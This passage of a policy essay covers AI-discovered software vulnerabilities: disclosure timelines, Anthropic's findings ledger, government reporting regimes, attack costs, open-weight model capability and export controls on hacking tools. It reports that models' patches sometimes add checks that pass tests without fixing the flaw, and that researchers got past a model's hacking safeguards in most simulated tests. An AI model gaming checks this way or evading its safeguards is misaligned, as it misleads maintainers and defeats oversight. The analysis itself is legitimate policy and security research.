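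1. A security researcher confirms that the flaw is real and sends Letterbox's two volunteers a private report, with a proposed fix if possible. The deadline runs from this report.
2. If the volunteers don't answer, Anthropic asks an outside coordinator for help, such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University.
3. Once the volunteers release a fix, Anthropic waits before publishing the full technical details, so that clinics have time to install the new version.
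4. If the deadline passes without a fix, Anthropic publishes anyway. Clinics can then protect themselves, for instance by taking Letterbox offline, and the prospect of publication gives the volunteers a reason to hurry.

The best-known deadline comes from Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for zero-days and gives software makers 90 days to release a fix. If a maker releases one in time, Google publishes the details 30 days later. In July 2025 Google also began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within about a week of doing so (Willis, 2025). The announcement names the product and the deadline but gives no technical details.

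Anthropic now considers 90 days too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets these new limits:

| Step | Reports sent before January 1, 2027 | Reports sent from that date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a high- or critical-severity flaw | After 90 days | After 30 days |
| Publish any other flaw | After 90 days | After 45 days |
| Turn to an outside coordinator if nobody replies | After 30 days | After 15 days |
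| Publish full details once a fix exists | After 45 days | After 30 days |
| Publish a flaw that attackers are already using | After 7 days | After 7 days |

A software maker who is close to a fix can get 14 more days, and Anthropic will agree to a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as in critical infrastructure. The new limits don't apply to findings that no person has reviewed.

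One of the company's two reasons for the change is that a flaw that one model finds is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it may not stay private for 90 days. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that somebody else finds the Letterbox flaw. Over 90 days, that chance rises to 27%. But if the volunteers need 60 days to write a fix, publishing after 30 days exposes the flaw to every attacker a month before the fix is ready, while waiting 60 days carries a 19% risk that somebody else finds it. A shorter deadline therefore helps the clinics only if it speeds up the fix or if they can act on the warning.

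Anthropic's other reason is that models can now help write fixes. This reason is more convincing for a one-line repair like Letterbox's than for a complicated one. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to repair six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely blocked every known way to exploit a flaw without breaking something else. Often they repaired only some of the vulnerable code, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the cause. The researchers chose hard cases, and newer models may do better, but a maintainer still has to read each patch.

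These deadlines are also not binding on anyone, including the finder. In November, Anthropic was still withholding some high- and critical-severity flaws that it had reported to maintainers more than 90 days earlier, and it gave them another 30 days.

### A hundred thousand flaws in a year

Organisations that assign identifiers to vulnerabilities recorded more than 100,000 new ones between January and mid-November 2026, over twice the total for all of 2025. *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (Loupia, 2026) takes the count from the security company VulnCheck, which believes researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI. Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of the new vulnerabilities, about the same share as before.

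Even if the percentage stays stable, the number of exploited flaws grows with the total, since 1.4% of the 2025 total would be fewer than 700 and 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that Google also found almost 100% growth in the number of exploitations.

Attackers seem to be exploiting few of the flaws that AI finds. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that in July VulnCheck put the share at about 1%. The share is lower for flaws credited to Anthropic. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) traced 442 flaws to the company and found that attackers had used two. The general rate would predict about six, and chance alone would produce two or fewer about 5% of the time, so the difference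 may be real but the evidence is weak. A low rate also wouldn't prove that the flaws were harmless, since the point of finding them first is to fix them before anyone attacks.

### What Anthropic's ledger can show

The most detailed public record of what happens after AI finds a flaw comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software. Anthropic (2026) reported these totals as of November 2:

| Stage | Findings |
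| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Repaired by maintainers | 629 |

The reports didn't all go through the same stages. Anthropic sent 3,225 of them straight to maintainers without the firms' check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. Human checking is the bottleneck. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), people had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 findings by early October.

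Alongside these totals, Anthropic keeps a ledger with an entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. At first the entry contains little more than a hash, a long code that a standard formula computes from the details of the flaw. Nobody can work back from the code to the flaw, and changing one word of the details would change the code. When Anthropic publishes the details, outsiders can recompute the code and confirm that the details haven't been altered. The date beside each code is weaker evidence, because it comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the code.

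Critics and Anthropic draw opposite conclusions from the same records. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger, and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. Garrity found that the ledger had gained 4,613 entries in two months but only 15 fixes. He concluded that the project was giving maintainers more reports than they could handle and that its findings were unimpressive.

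Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that the 217 are part of the 629. The larger number includes every reported flaw that a maintainer has since repaired, whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic, and it fits the longer trend better. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded 97 repairs on May 22, so maintainers have since repaired about 100 a month. The figure of 15 in two months is probably low because Anthropic updates the ledger's labels slowly.

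Garrity also seems to have misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people are finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as an entry that matches another of the company's own findings. Entries for flaws that somebody else had already reported are counted among the 419 withdrawn, along with entries Anthropic has retracted or edited. Anthropic may well be right that models increasingly find the same flaws as each other, but the duplicates aren't evidence of it.

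Even on the company's count, maintainers have repaired only 12% of the flaws reported to them. Many had little time to do so, since nearly two thirds of the ledger's entries appeared after September 8. The company counts a flaw as repaired as soon as the maintainer releases a fix, even if hardly anyone has installed it.

Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real needs similar care, because it covers only the 17% that outside firms reviewed and includes flaws that someone had already reported or that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the first 34 reports he assessed and rated six as low severity. VulnCheck attributes those reports to Anthropic's automated scanner. If so, no firm had checked them, and they are little evidence about the 94.2% figure, though they do suggest what a maintainer can expect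 from unchecked findings. Severity ratings also cause friction, because from January they will decide whether a maker gets 30 days or 45. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws high or critical and maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Anthropic usually defers to the maintainer when they disagree.

The ledger leaves out the companies that use Anthropic's models on their own code. By June, those companies had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but no public record shows how many they have repaired. Both sides of the argument also have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells the models and VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities.

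### Europe, China and the United States

Three recent legal designs give governments a role in this process. They differ most in how early the government learns of a flaw and what it may then do.

| | EU Cyber Resilience Act | China's 2021 rules | US clearinghouse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who reports | Manufacturers | Makers of network products | Companies that choose to take part |
| Trigger | Somebody is maliciously exploiting the flaw | The maker learns of the flaw | None |
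| Deadline | 24 hours for a first warning | 48 hours | None |
| Who hears after the maker | A national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | The industry ministry | Possibly the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA |
| What they may do | Alert other national teams and, if necessary, the public | Share it with other state bodies | Check flaws and coordinate repairs; the order is silent on other uses |

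The European duty took effect on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of having a fix. It sends each report to the national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, at the same time. The national team normally passes the reports to its counterparts wherever the product is on sale, though it can delay this for security reasons. The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the flaw and how to protect themselves. Letterbox's volunteers would probably be exempt because they don't sell the program.

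The Act requires manufacturers to report a flaw only once it is exploited, so they don't have to report most of the flaws that AI finds. If 1.4% of flaws are exploited, manufacturers worldwide would have had about 1,400 to report this year instead of 100,000. However, the Act does nothing to speed up the reporting of flaws before they are exploited, although anyone may report them voluntarily.

China's rules, in force since September 2021, require a product's maker to inform the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning of a flaw, whether or not anyone has exploited it. They generally forbid researchers to publish before a fix exists, and they forbid anyone to give unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. The ministry therefore often knows about a flaw while every user is still exposed to it.

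This conflicts with coordinated disclosure, as an early case shows. In November 2021 an Alibaba Cloud engineer found Log4Shell and privately told the foundation that maintains the logging software. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't also told the ministry promptly.

The state may be using these reports to carry out cyberattacks. In 2023 researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares flaws with a body whose partners include an arm of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that the rules might help explain a rise in Chinese use of zero-days. Neither finding links a particular report to a particular attack, but the intelligence agency has access to the reports, and the rules don't stop it from using them.

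Europe's law raised the same worry in October 2023, when more than 50 security experts warned that early reports would give dozens of agencies a running list of unrepaired flaws. They asked for a ban on using the reports for intelligence or attack. The adopted Act contains no express ban, but the flaws it covers are less tempting to use for those purposes because at least one attacker already has them. Only China's rules make companies hand over unexploited zero-days, which are more useful to a spy. A central store of either kind of flaw is also an attractive target for thieves, and AI makes the Chinese store larger.

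The American design relies on cooperation. Section 2(d) of the White House's June 2 order gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate scanning so that participants don't all search the same code. It is also meant to check flaws, rank them and help distribute patches. Nobody has to report anything to it, so a company that finds the Letterbox flaw could tell the volunteers first, the clearinghouse first, or neither.

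But the clearinghouse also looks for flaws itself, so the government may learn of a flaw before the maker does. The order sets no deadline for telling the maker, and it doesn't forbid the NSA from using what it learns there for spying. Companies have little reason to hand over their findings if they suspect the agency might keep them secret.

### Deciding whether to keep a flaw

The United States already has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to repair a flaw or use it to spy. Under its charter, which the White House published in 2017, an agency that learns of an unpublished flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which consults other agencies. The agencies weigh the flaw's value for intelligence or police work against how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do and how likely others are to find the flaw.

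Agencies have five business days to respond and, if they disagree, about seven more to negotiate. A board that normally meets monthly settles any remaining dispute. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, an agency tells the product's maker, within seven business days when possible. The maker could therefore wait about eight weeks to learn of a contested flaw, nearly twice as long as Anthropic will soon allow between reporting a serious flaw and publishing it.

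The procedure also developed when there were far fewer flaws to review. The government disclosed 39 through it in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had kept secret in earlier years. Anthropic alone has reported more than 5,000. If the clearinghouse finds flaws at close to that pace, the board can't discuss each one. Defenders of the process can answer that the board wouldn't need to, because hardly any agency would want to keep a minor flaw in Letterbox secret, and undisputed cases never reach the board. For that to work, flaws must be disclosed automatically unless an agency objects within a few days.

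Speed is a bigger problem for the flaws the government keeps, which the board normally reviews once a year. Keeping a flaw is safest when no one else is likely to find it. In 2017 researchers at RAND, another think tank, estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of zero-days in a year. If AI raised the chance to 10% a month, someone else would have a 72% chance of finding a given flaw before its first annual review. Until someone publishes a reliable current rate, a review every month or two would be a sensible precaution.

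A simpler rule would keep the clearinghouse's findings out of this process. The clearinghouse would report every flaw it received or found to the maker at once, and the NSA could not use those flaws for spying. The agency would lose some opportunities, but it could still look for flaws elsewhere. Companies would also have a reason to take part.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI faced a harder choice about disclosure when their unreleased models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly to the US government, and consulted it about what to disclose and when (Anthropic, 2026). They withheld the names of the algorithms, the methods they used, and the exact dates of discovery. The weaknesses don't affect the government's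 new post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public.

No software maker could patch these weaknesses, because they are in the mathematics. Everyone who uses the affected algorithms has to replace them, which takes most organisations years. Both companies now plan to finish moving to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Publishing a method of attack after 30 or even 90 days would expose nearly all users before they could replace the algorithms.

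In July, by contrast, Anthropic published two other attacks found with Claude. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and one on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most common way to encrypt data. Neither attack affected any system in use, so other researchers could check the work without putting anyone at risk.

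Withholding so much in December also caused confusion. On December 2, the NSA had urged a faster move to the new standards without identifying the algorithms. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, calls the disclosure messy and confusing, partly because Anthropic had just published an unrelated paper on possible weaknesses in post-quantum algorithms. Without details, people guessed that attackers would soon be able to break into banks. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, report that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets. Google's early announcements avoid much of this confusion because they name the product and give a date for the details.

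One argument for not naming the algorithms is that knowing where a flaw is makes it much easier to exploit, as the tests of web-hacking agents showed. A rival laboratory with a strong model might need only the name to find the weakness. Withholding the names also harms users less than withholding the details of an ordinary flaw would, because the advice to adopt the post-quantum standards is the same whichever older algorithm is weak. But two companies found the weaknesses independently, so a third may too, and secrecy can only delay that.

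Telling the government first was reasonable too, since it sets the standards and can press banks and network operators to change. But doing so also gave the NSA, an intelligence agency, advance knowledge of a weakness in cryptography that foreigners use. The NSA's public call to migrate shows that it didn't simply keep the discovery to itself. It could still use the weakness against anyone who is slow to migrate, and outsiders can't tell how long it has known.

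None of the three legal designs clearly governed the choice. The European duty applies to manufacturers whose products are under attack, China's to makers of network products, and the American clearinghouse is voluntary. A rule for such cases could let a finder withhold the method for as long as migration reasonably takes, on several conditions:

- The finder tells the bodies that set cryptographic standards, including some outside the United States, as well as its own government.
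- Independent cryptographers examine the finding in confidence and publish their view of how practical an attack is.
- The finder publishes a hash of the full finding, as Anthropic does in its ledger, so that others can later check what it knew.
- The government may not use the weakness for spying, and it reviews the secrecy every few months against a published end date.

The ban on spying would be the hardest condition to enforce, because outsiders rarely see how an intelligence agency breaks a code. The companies would object to anything that discourages the research. They argue in their statement that slowing it would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. A duty that begins only when a company finds something does give the company a reason not to look, so lawmakers would also have to require testing of new models for this ability.

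## Limiting computing power, and how fast hacking ability spreads

Defenders need to repair the flaws that AI finds before attackers get a model that can find them too. Governments hope to delay attackers by controlling computing power, because training a strong model takes thousands of advanced chips and only a few companies make those chips. Laws use a threshold of computing power to decide which models a rule covers. They also control access to computing power by restricting chip exports and requiring checks on who rents chips from cloud companies.

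### Thresholds, chips and cloud customers

The European Union's training threshold of 10^25 FLOP and California's threshold of 10^26 are already in force. New York's threshold, also 10^26, takes effect on January 1, 2027. At the federal level, President Biden's 2023 executive order made developers report training runs above 10^26, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Chip controls regulate hardware. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rule a year later. It relaxed the rule in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for chips such as Nvidia's H200 and began deciding case by case, though it kept the presumption for more powerful chips. The controls apply to shipping chips, so a Chinese developer can usually rent the same chips in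 a data centre in another country. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the government require licences for such rentals too.

Among rules on computing power, identity checks on cloud customers are the most closely connected with hacking. In January 2021 Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify who their foreign customers were, because foreign hackers were renting American servers for their attacks. The department did not propose a rule until January 2024. The proposal also required cloud companies to report any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, a requirement taken from Biden's order. The rule was still only a proposal a year later, when Trump revoked Biden's order and so removed the basis for the reporting requirement. The 2021 order remained in force, but it only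 directs the department to write a rule and doesn't itself require cloud companies to check their customers' identities.

### The arithmetic of a training threshold

Anyone who knows two numbers about a model can estimate its training computation. For each token it reads in training, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. That gives

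training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. A made-up model with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

This is 29% of the European threshold and 3% of California's. The model would have to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach even the European one.

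The numbers are realistic. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, has published similar numbers for Kimi K2.5, the open-weight model that AgentFlow used to find ten zero-days in Chrome. Kimi K2.5 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on about 30 trillion tokens, which comes to roughly 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Unless its later training used an unusual amount of computing power, it too falls below both thresholds.

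That later training, called post-training, is a further problem. The developer trains a finished base model further, for instance by having it attempt tasks and rewarding success. Z.ai said it built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* likewise describes that model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training. European and Californian law both count the computing power used in a developer's later training towards a model's total. But the base model may account for most of that total, so two models with nearly the same total can differ greatly in how well they hack.

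Regulators can still use thresholds to identify the leading companies early and require them to test their models. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will take before it starts, and the companies that first reach a new level of hacking ability have so far been among the largest users of computation. Thresholds are much less effective for identifying companies that reach the same ability a few months later with less computation, and those are the companies likely to publish their models' parameters.

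### What an attack costs

Using a model takes far less computation than training it. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a reasonable figure for chips that developers widely used in 2024, and rents for $2 an hour.

| Job | Chip-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AgentFlow's search for Chrome flaws | 32,000 | $65,000 |
| Training the made-up model | 2 million | $4 million |
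| A training run at the European threshold | 7 million | $14 million |
| A training run at California's threshold | 69 million | $139 million |

If the rental price doubled, the Chrome search would still cost only about $129,000. A cloud company that checked the customer's identity would see an order for 192 chips for a week, which a university or start-up might place. A gang could also split the order among several companies or use a stolen identity. Identity checks would be more useful after an attack, when investigators want to know who rented the machines.

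Breaking into a network costs less than finding new flaws in a browser. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 estimate by Britain's NCSC that one full attempt at a simulated company network costs about £65. No public model had completed that simulation at the time, though the best got more than halfway. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave a cost of about $85 for an attempt at its 32-step network, "The Last Ones", with Claude Opus 4.6. An attempt cost $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices.

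DeepSeek's price is less alarming than it looks, because the model did not get far into the network. An attacker cares about the cost per success. If an attempt costs $46 and works one time in ten, each break-in costs $460 on average. By December, the cost per success had fallen sharply. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro's successful attacks on AISI's newer simulated networks cost about $42 each.

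An experiment on the Firefox browser measured the cost of attacking real software. Mozilla publishes Firefox's security fixes in its public code before it ships them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) had GLM-5.3 study those fixes and build a web page that would steal a file from anyone who opened it. The model succeeded against all six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. Letterbox's volunteers would give attackers the same opportunity if they posted the missing check in their public code on Monday and released the new version on Friday.

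The $1,000 figure doesn't include everything Ament and colleagues spent on the Firefox work, which came to a total of more than $100,000 with the test environment and early trials. The attacks on the latest versions also needed a separate, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about another $100,000 of spending. An amateur couldn't have done this for $1,000 in October, but somebody who copied a working setup might.

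Prices are also falling. According to AISI, on hacking tasks that both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. Costs on such tasks are only a rough guide to the price of harder work, such as browser exploits. Even at current prices, no plausible limit on computing power would put these attacks out of reach of an organised gang that already has the model.

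### From Kimi K3 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

A limit on training might still keep the model itself from attackers for a time. How long depends on how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, since attackers can use open-weight models without any developer watching.

Moonshot offered Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, through its own servers on July 16 and planned to publish the parameters by July 27. British and American government testers examined it in between, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* found it well behind the leading closed models. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. It did not get as far as running its own code on any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models did so on about 20. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for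 the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts.

The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison overstates what an ordinary customer could get from them. Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of its attempted attacks. Its one success in ten attempts offers little reassurance, because by the Wilson formula that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2% to 40%, and an attacker can often try again.

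The zero on code execution is stronger evidence of a gap, but it was out of date within weeks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that in Z.ai's own tests, the model trailed only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compare GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but the American government's testers also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

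Estimates of the lag differ somewhat because they rely on different tests:

- In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier on short hacking tasks, and like one released almost seven months earlier on simulated networks. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months.
- In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placed GLM-5.3 where the best closed models had stood six to seven months before. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a shorter lag of four months for general ability, measured in May.
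- On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matched Moonshot's newest model with Anthropic's restricted model of June. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November, so the lag was four or five months.

The December comparison used three new simulated networks with stronger security than the older ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network, and Anthropic has released better models since June. AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held while the models anyone can download have become more capable. The Commerce Department forced Mythos 5 and one other model offline on June 12. Less than six months later, anyone with enough chips could run a model that matched Mythos 5 on these tests, and the government could not take that model offline by sending a letter.

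Moonshot had tried to prevent something like this. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed hacking-related data and practice environments from the model's training but kept general coding skills. The model might have been more dangerous without these removals, though nobody outside Moonshot can tell by how much. But the result fits Meserole's statement to Congress that general-purpose models are the best at hacking.

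In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) drew the strongest conclusion from this trend in June, but it was premature. The best open-weight model then scored 24% on ExploitBench, and its July successor still couldn't run code on any target. Restrictions on Mythos held back some attackers through the summer. Uren's argument is now much stronger for models at Mythos 5's level, but it doesn't apply to the newest closed models, which no open model matches yet.

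### How much time chip controls buy

The best open-weight models come from China, so American chip controls bear directly on the companies that set the length of this lag. A simple calculation shows what the controls could achieve. Suppose better methods cut the training computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *g* each year, and a rival has *k* times less computing power than the leader. If both put the same share of it into training, the rival catches up with the leader's present ability after

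delay in years = log *k* / log *g*.

A developer with a tenth of the computing power would be 2.1 years behind if methods improve threefold a year, and one year behind if they improve tenfold. The measured lag in hacking is much shorter than both. At threefold improvement, a six-month lag corresponds to having only 1.7 times less computing power. Chinese developers may therefore have more computing power for training than the controls were supposed to leave them, or they may be catching up in ways that need little computing power.

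Distillation is one such way. A developer that trains on a stronger model's answers doesn't have to repeat all the trial and error that produced them. Collecting ten billion tokens of answers at $20 per million, for example, would cost $200,000, a tiny fraction of the price of a training run at California's threshold. The developer must still train its own model, but chip controls don't stop it from collecting the answers. Limits on bulk use of hosted models might stop it, if the companies hosting them can spot thousands of accounts working together.

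The evidence that distillation explains the short lag is mostly circumstantial. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if safeguards kept the American models from writing working exploits, because a model trained on their answers would then have seen few examples. If so, safeguard classifiers on hosted models limit what copies can do as well as what customers can do. But the protection didn't last, because GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro improved through post-training, in which a model can learn from its own successful attempts.

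Post-training also provides the best argument for chip controls. Moonshot AI credits the gains of Kimi K3.1 Pro to a large increase in computing power, so a shortage of chips would presumably have weakened or delayed the model. The lag shrank between 2025 and 2026, but nobody knows whether it would have shrunk faster without the controls. The controls also barely burden defenders in the United States and allied countries, who can still buy chips, whereas nearly every restriction on models blocks some defensive work.

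A few extra months are worth having if defenders use them. Mozilla could ship more fixes, and a few hundred clinics could install a new version of Letterbox. But the delay would not protect the clinics from a foreign intelligence service, which can get a few hundred chips for its own use regardless of export rules. Relaxing the controls on the H200 probably shortens the delay, and a government that does so for commercial reasons should take that lost time into account.

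### Rules on releasing weights

A law could restrict the publication of a model's parameters, also called its weights. The White House's voluntary framework reportedly does not apply to open models after their release. Europe's AI Act goes further, removing its exemptions for free and open models from those that cross the 10^25 threshold. The Act's duties also apply to foreign developers who put a model on the European market. But the Act does not require approval before release, and nobody can recall the weights afterwards.

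Requiring safeguards inside the model would achieve little. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.3 has some safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. A better safeguard would have stopped those techniques, but someone with the weights can train the refusals away.

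A rule can do more if it applies before a model's weights are published. Moonshot first offers a model on its own servers, which gives outsiders a chance to test it. The British and American testers published their results on Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights. A law could make this period of server-only access compulsory, lengthen it, and let a regulator stop the release if the model is too good at hacking. During this period, the developer can still monitor users and close accounts, and defenders can use the model to search their own code for flaws.

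The regulator would need to compare an open model with what attackers can already download or use without checks. Moonshot's standard is weaker. The company says it aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". An open model equal to Mythos 5 would meet that standard, because Mythos 5 already exists. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations, so the open model would give most attackers an ability they didn't have before.

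Rules could also apply to companies that host open models for others. Stored at half a byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 trillion bytes, which would fill 18 chips with 80 billion bytes of memory each. Few people own that much hardware, so most pay a hosting company for each request. These companies could run safeguard classifiers, but none of the providers that Ament and colleagues used for the Firefox attacks blocked anything. Requiring them to do so would stop careless attackers, but a gang could get around the rule by renting 18 chips directly for about $36 an hour. Capable models also need less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

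Restricting open models would hurt defenders much more than chip controls would. A hospital that runs an open model on its own machines doesn't have to send its code to a foreign company, ask anyone for approval, or worry that an export order will cut it off. Moonshot argues that open models let more organisations check their own software, including old programs that get little attention, and Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. A permanent ban on capable open models would take these benefits from people outside Glasswing, while a delay of a few months would mostly postpone them.

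The United States could impose such a delay on its own developers, but they don't make the best open-weight models. The country would lose American alternatives to Kimi and GLM, and attackers could still use both. Europe could fine a Chinese company that does business there, but it couldn't remove copies of the company's model from the internet. China has more power over these releases than anyone else, and in October it proposed export controls on AI hacking tools, citing the danger to critical infrastructure. It isn't clear whether the draft would cover the weights of a general-purpose model. If China had required developers to wait three months after launching a model before publishing its weights, Moonshot couldn't have published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights until late January 2027.

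## Controlling hacking tools

China's proposed export controls on AI hacking tools have a Western precedent. In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a pact on arms and dual-use exports, added certain hacking tools to their control list. The Arrangement now has 42 members, including the United States, Russia and most of Europe. It isn't legally binding, so each member has to write the list into its own law.

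The members were responding to sales of surveillance tools. Reports after the 2011 Arab Spring revealed that Western companies had supplied spyware to governments accused of serious human rights violations (Bromley and Maletta, 2025, *Export Controls and Spyware*). The controls were meant to require a licence for such sales, but the first American attempt to apply them would also have covered much of the work of security researchers.

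### What counts as intrusion software

The 2013 list introduced the term "intrusion software". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015) reproduces the definition. The software must be designed or modified "to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools,' or to defeat 'protective countermeasures'", such as antivirus programs or sandboxes. It must also take or change data, or make a program run instructions from outside.

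An exploit that escapes a browser's sandbox fits this definition. The Letterbox script probably doesn't, because it takes a password file without defeating any protection. The definition therefore covers sophisticated spyware better than the simple attacks many clinics face.

The controls apply to systems that create, deliver or command intrusion software, and to "technology" (technical information) for developing it, but not to the intrusion software itself. If a police force spies on a journalist's phone, the program on the phone isn't controlled, but the company that sold the police the console for commanding it needed an export licence. One advantage is that a journalist who carries an infected phone across a border hasn't exported a controlled item.

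### The American draft of 2015

In May 2015 BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, proposed requiring a licence to export these items to any country except Canada, with exceptions only for work on behalf of the US government. The draft expressly covered penetration-testing products that use intrusion software to find weaknesses. Rapid7's *Wassenaar Arrangement Frequently Asked Questions* (2015) warned that this included the commercial versions of Metasploit, the company's widely used testing toolkit. BIS also planned to refuse most licences for products that supported zero-day exploits, and could demand parts of an applicant's source code.

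The control on technology, which covered "proprietary research" on exploiting computers, alarmed researchers most. If an American had found a way to exploit a flaw in a German company's browser, publishing the method would have needed no licence, because export law exempts published information. Explaining it privately to the company's engineers in Berlin, or to a German colleague in the United States, might have needed one. The draft therefore put a burden on coordinated disclosure that it didn't put on immediate publication.

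BIS received almost 300 comments. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021), many commenters argued that the draft covered far more than its authors intended, required licences for legitimate business, and could cripple research. The United States dropped the draft and went back to the other members to renegotiate the list itself. In December 2017 they published three changes:

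- The entries for hardware and software now refer to "command and control" of intrusion software, which describes attackers' tools more closely than the old wording about operating or communicating with it.
- The control on technology no longer applies to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to a cyber incident.
- Products that only deliver ordinary software updates, with the owner's permission, are exempt.

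The exemption for disclosure applies only if the recipient is responsible for fixing the problem or coordinating the repair, and the exchange serves that purpose. It covers sending an exploit method to Letterbox's volunteers, but not to a friend who collects such methods.

### How the licence exception works

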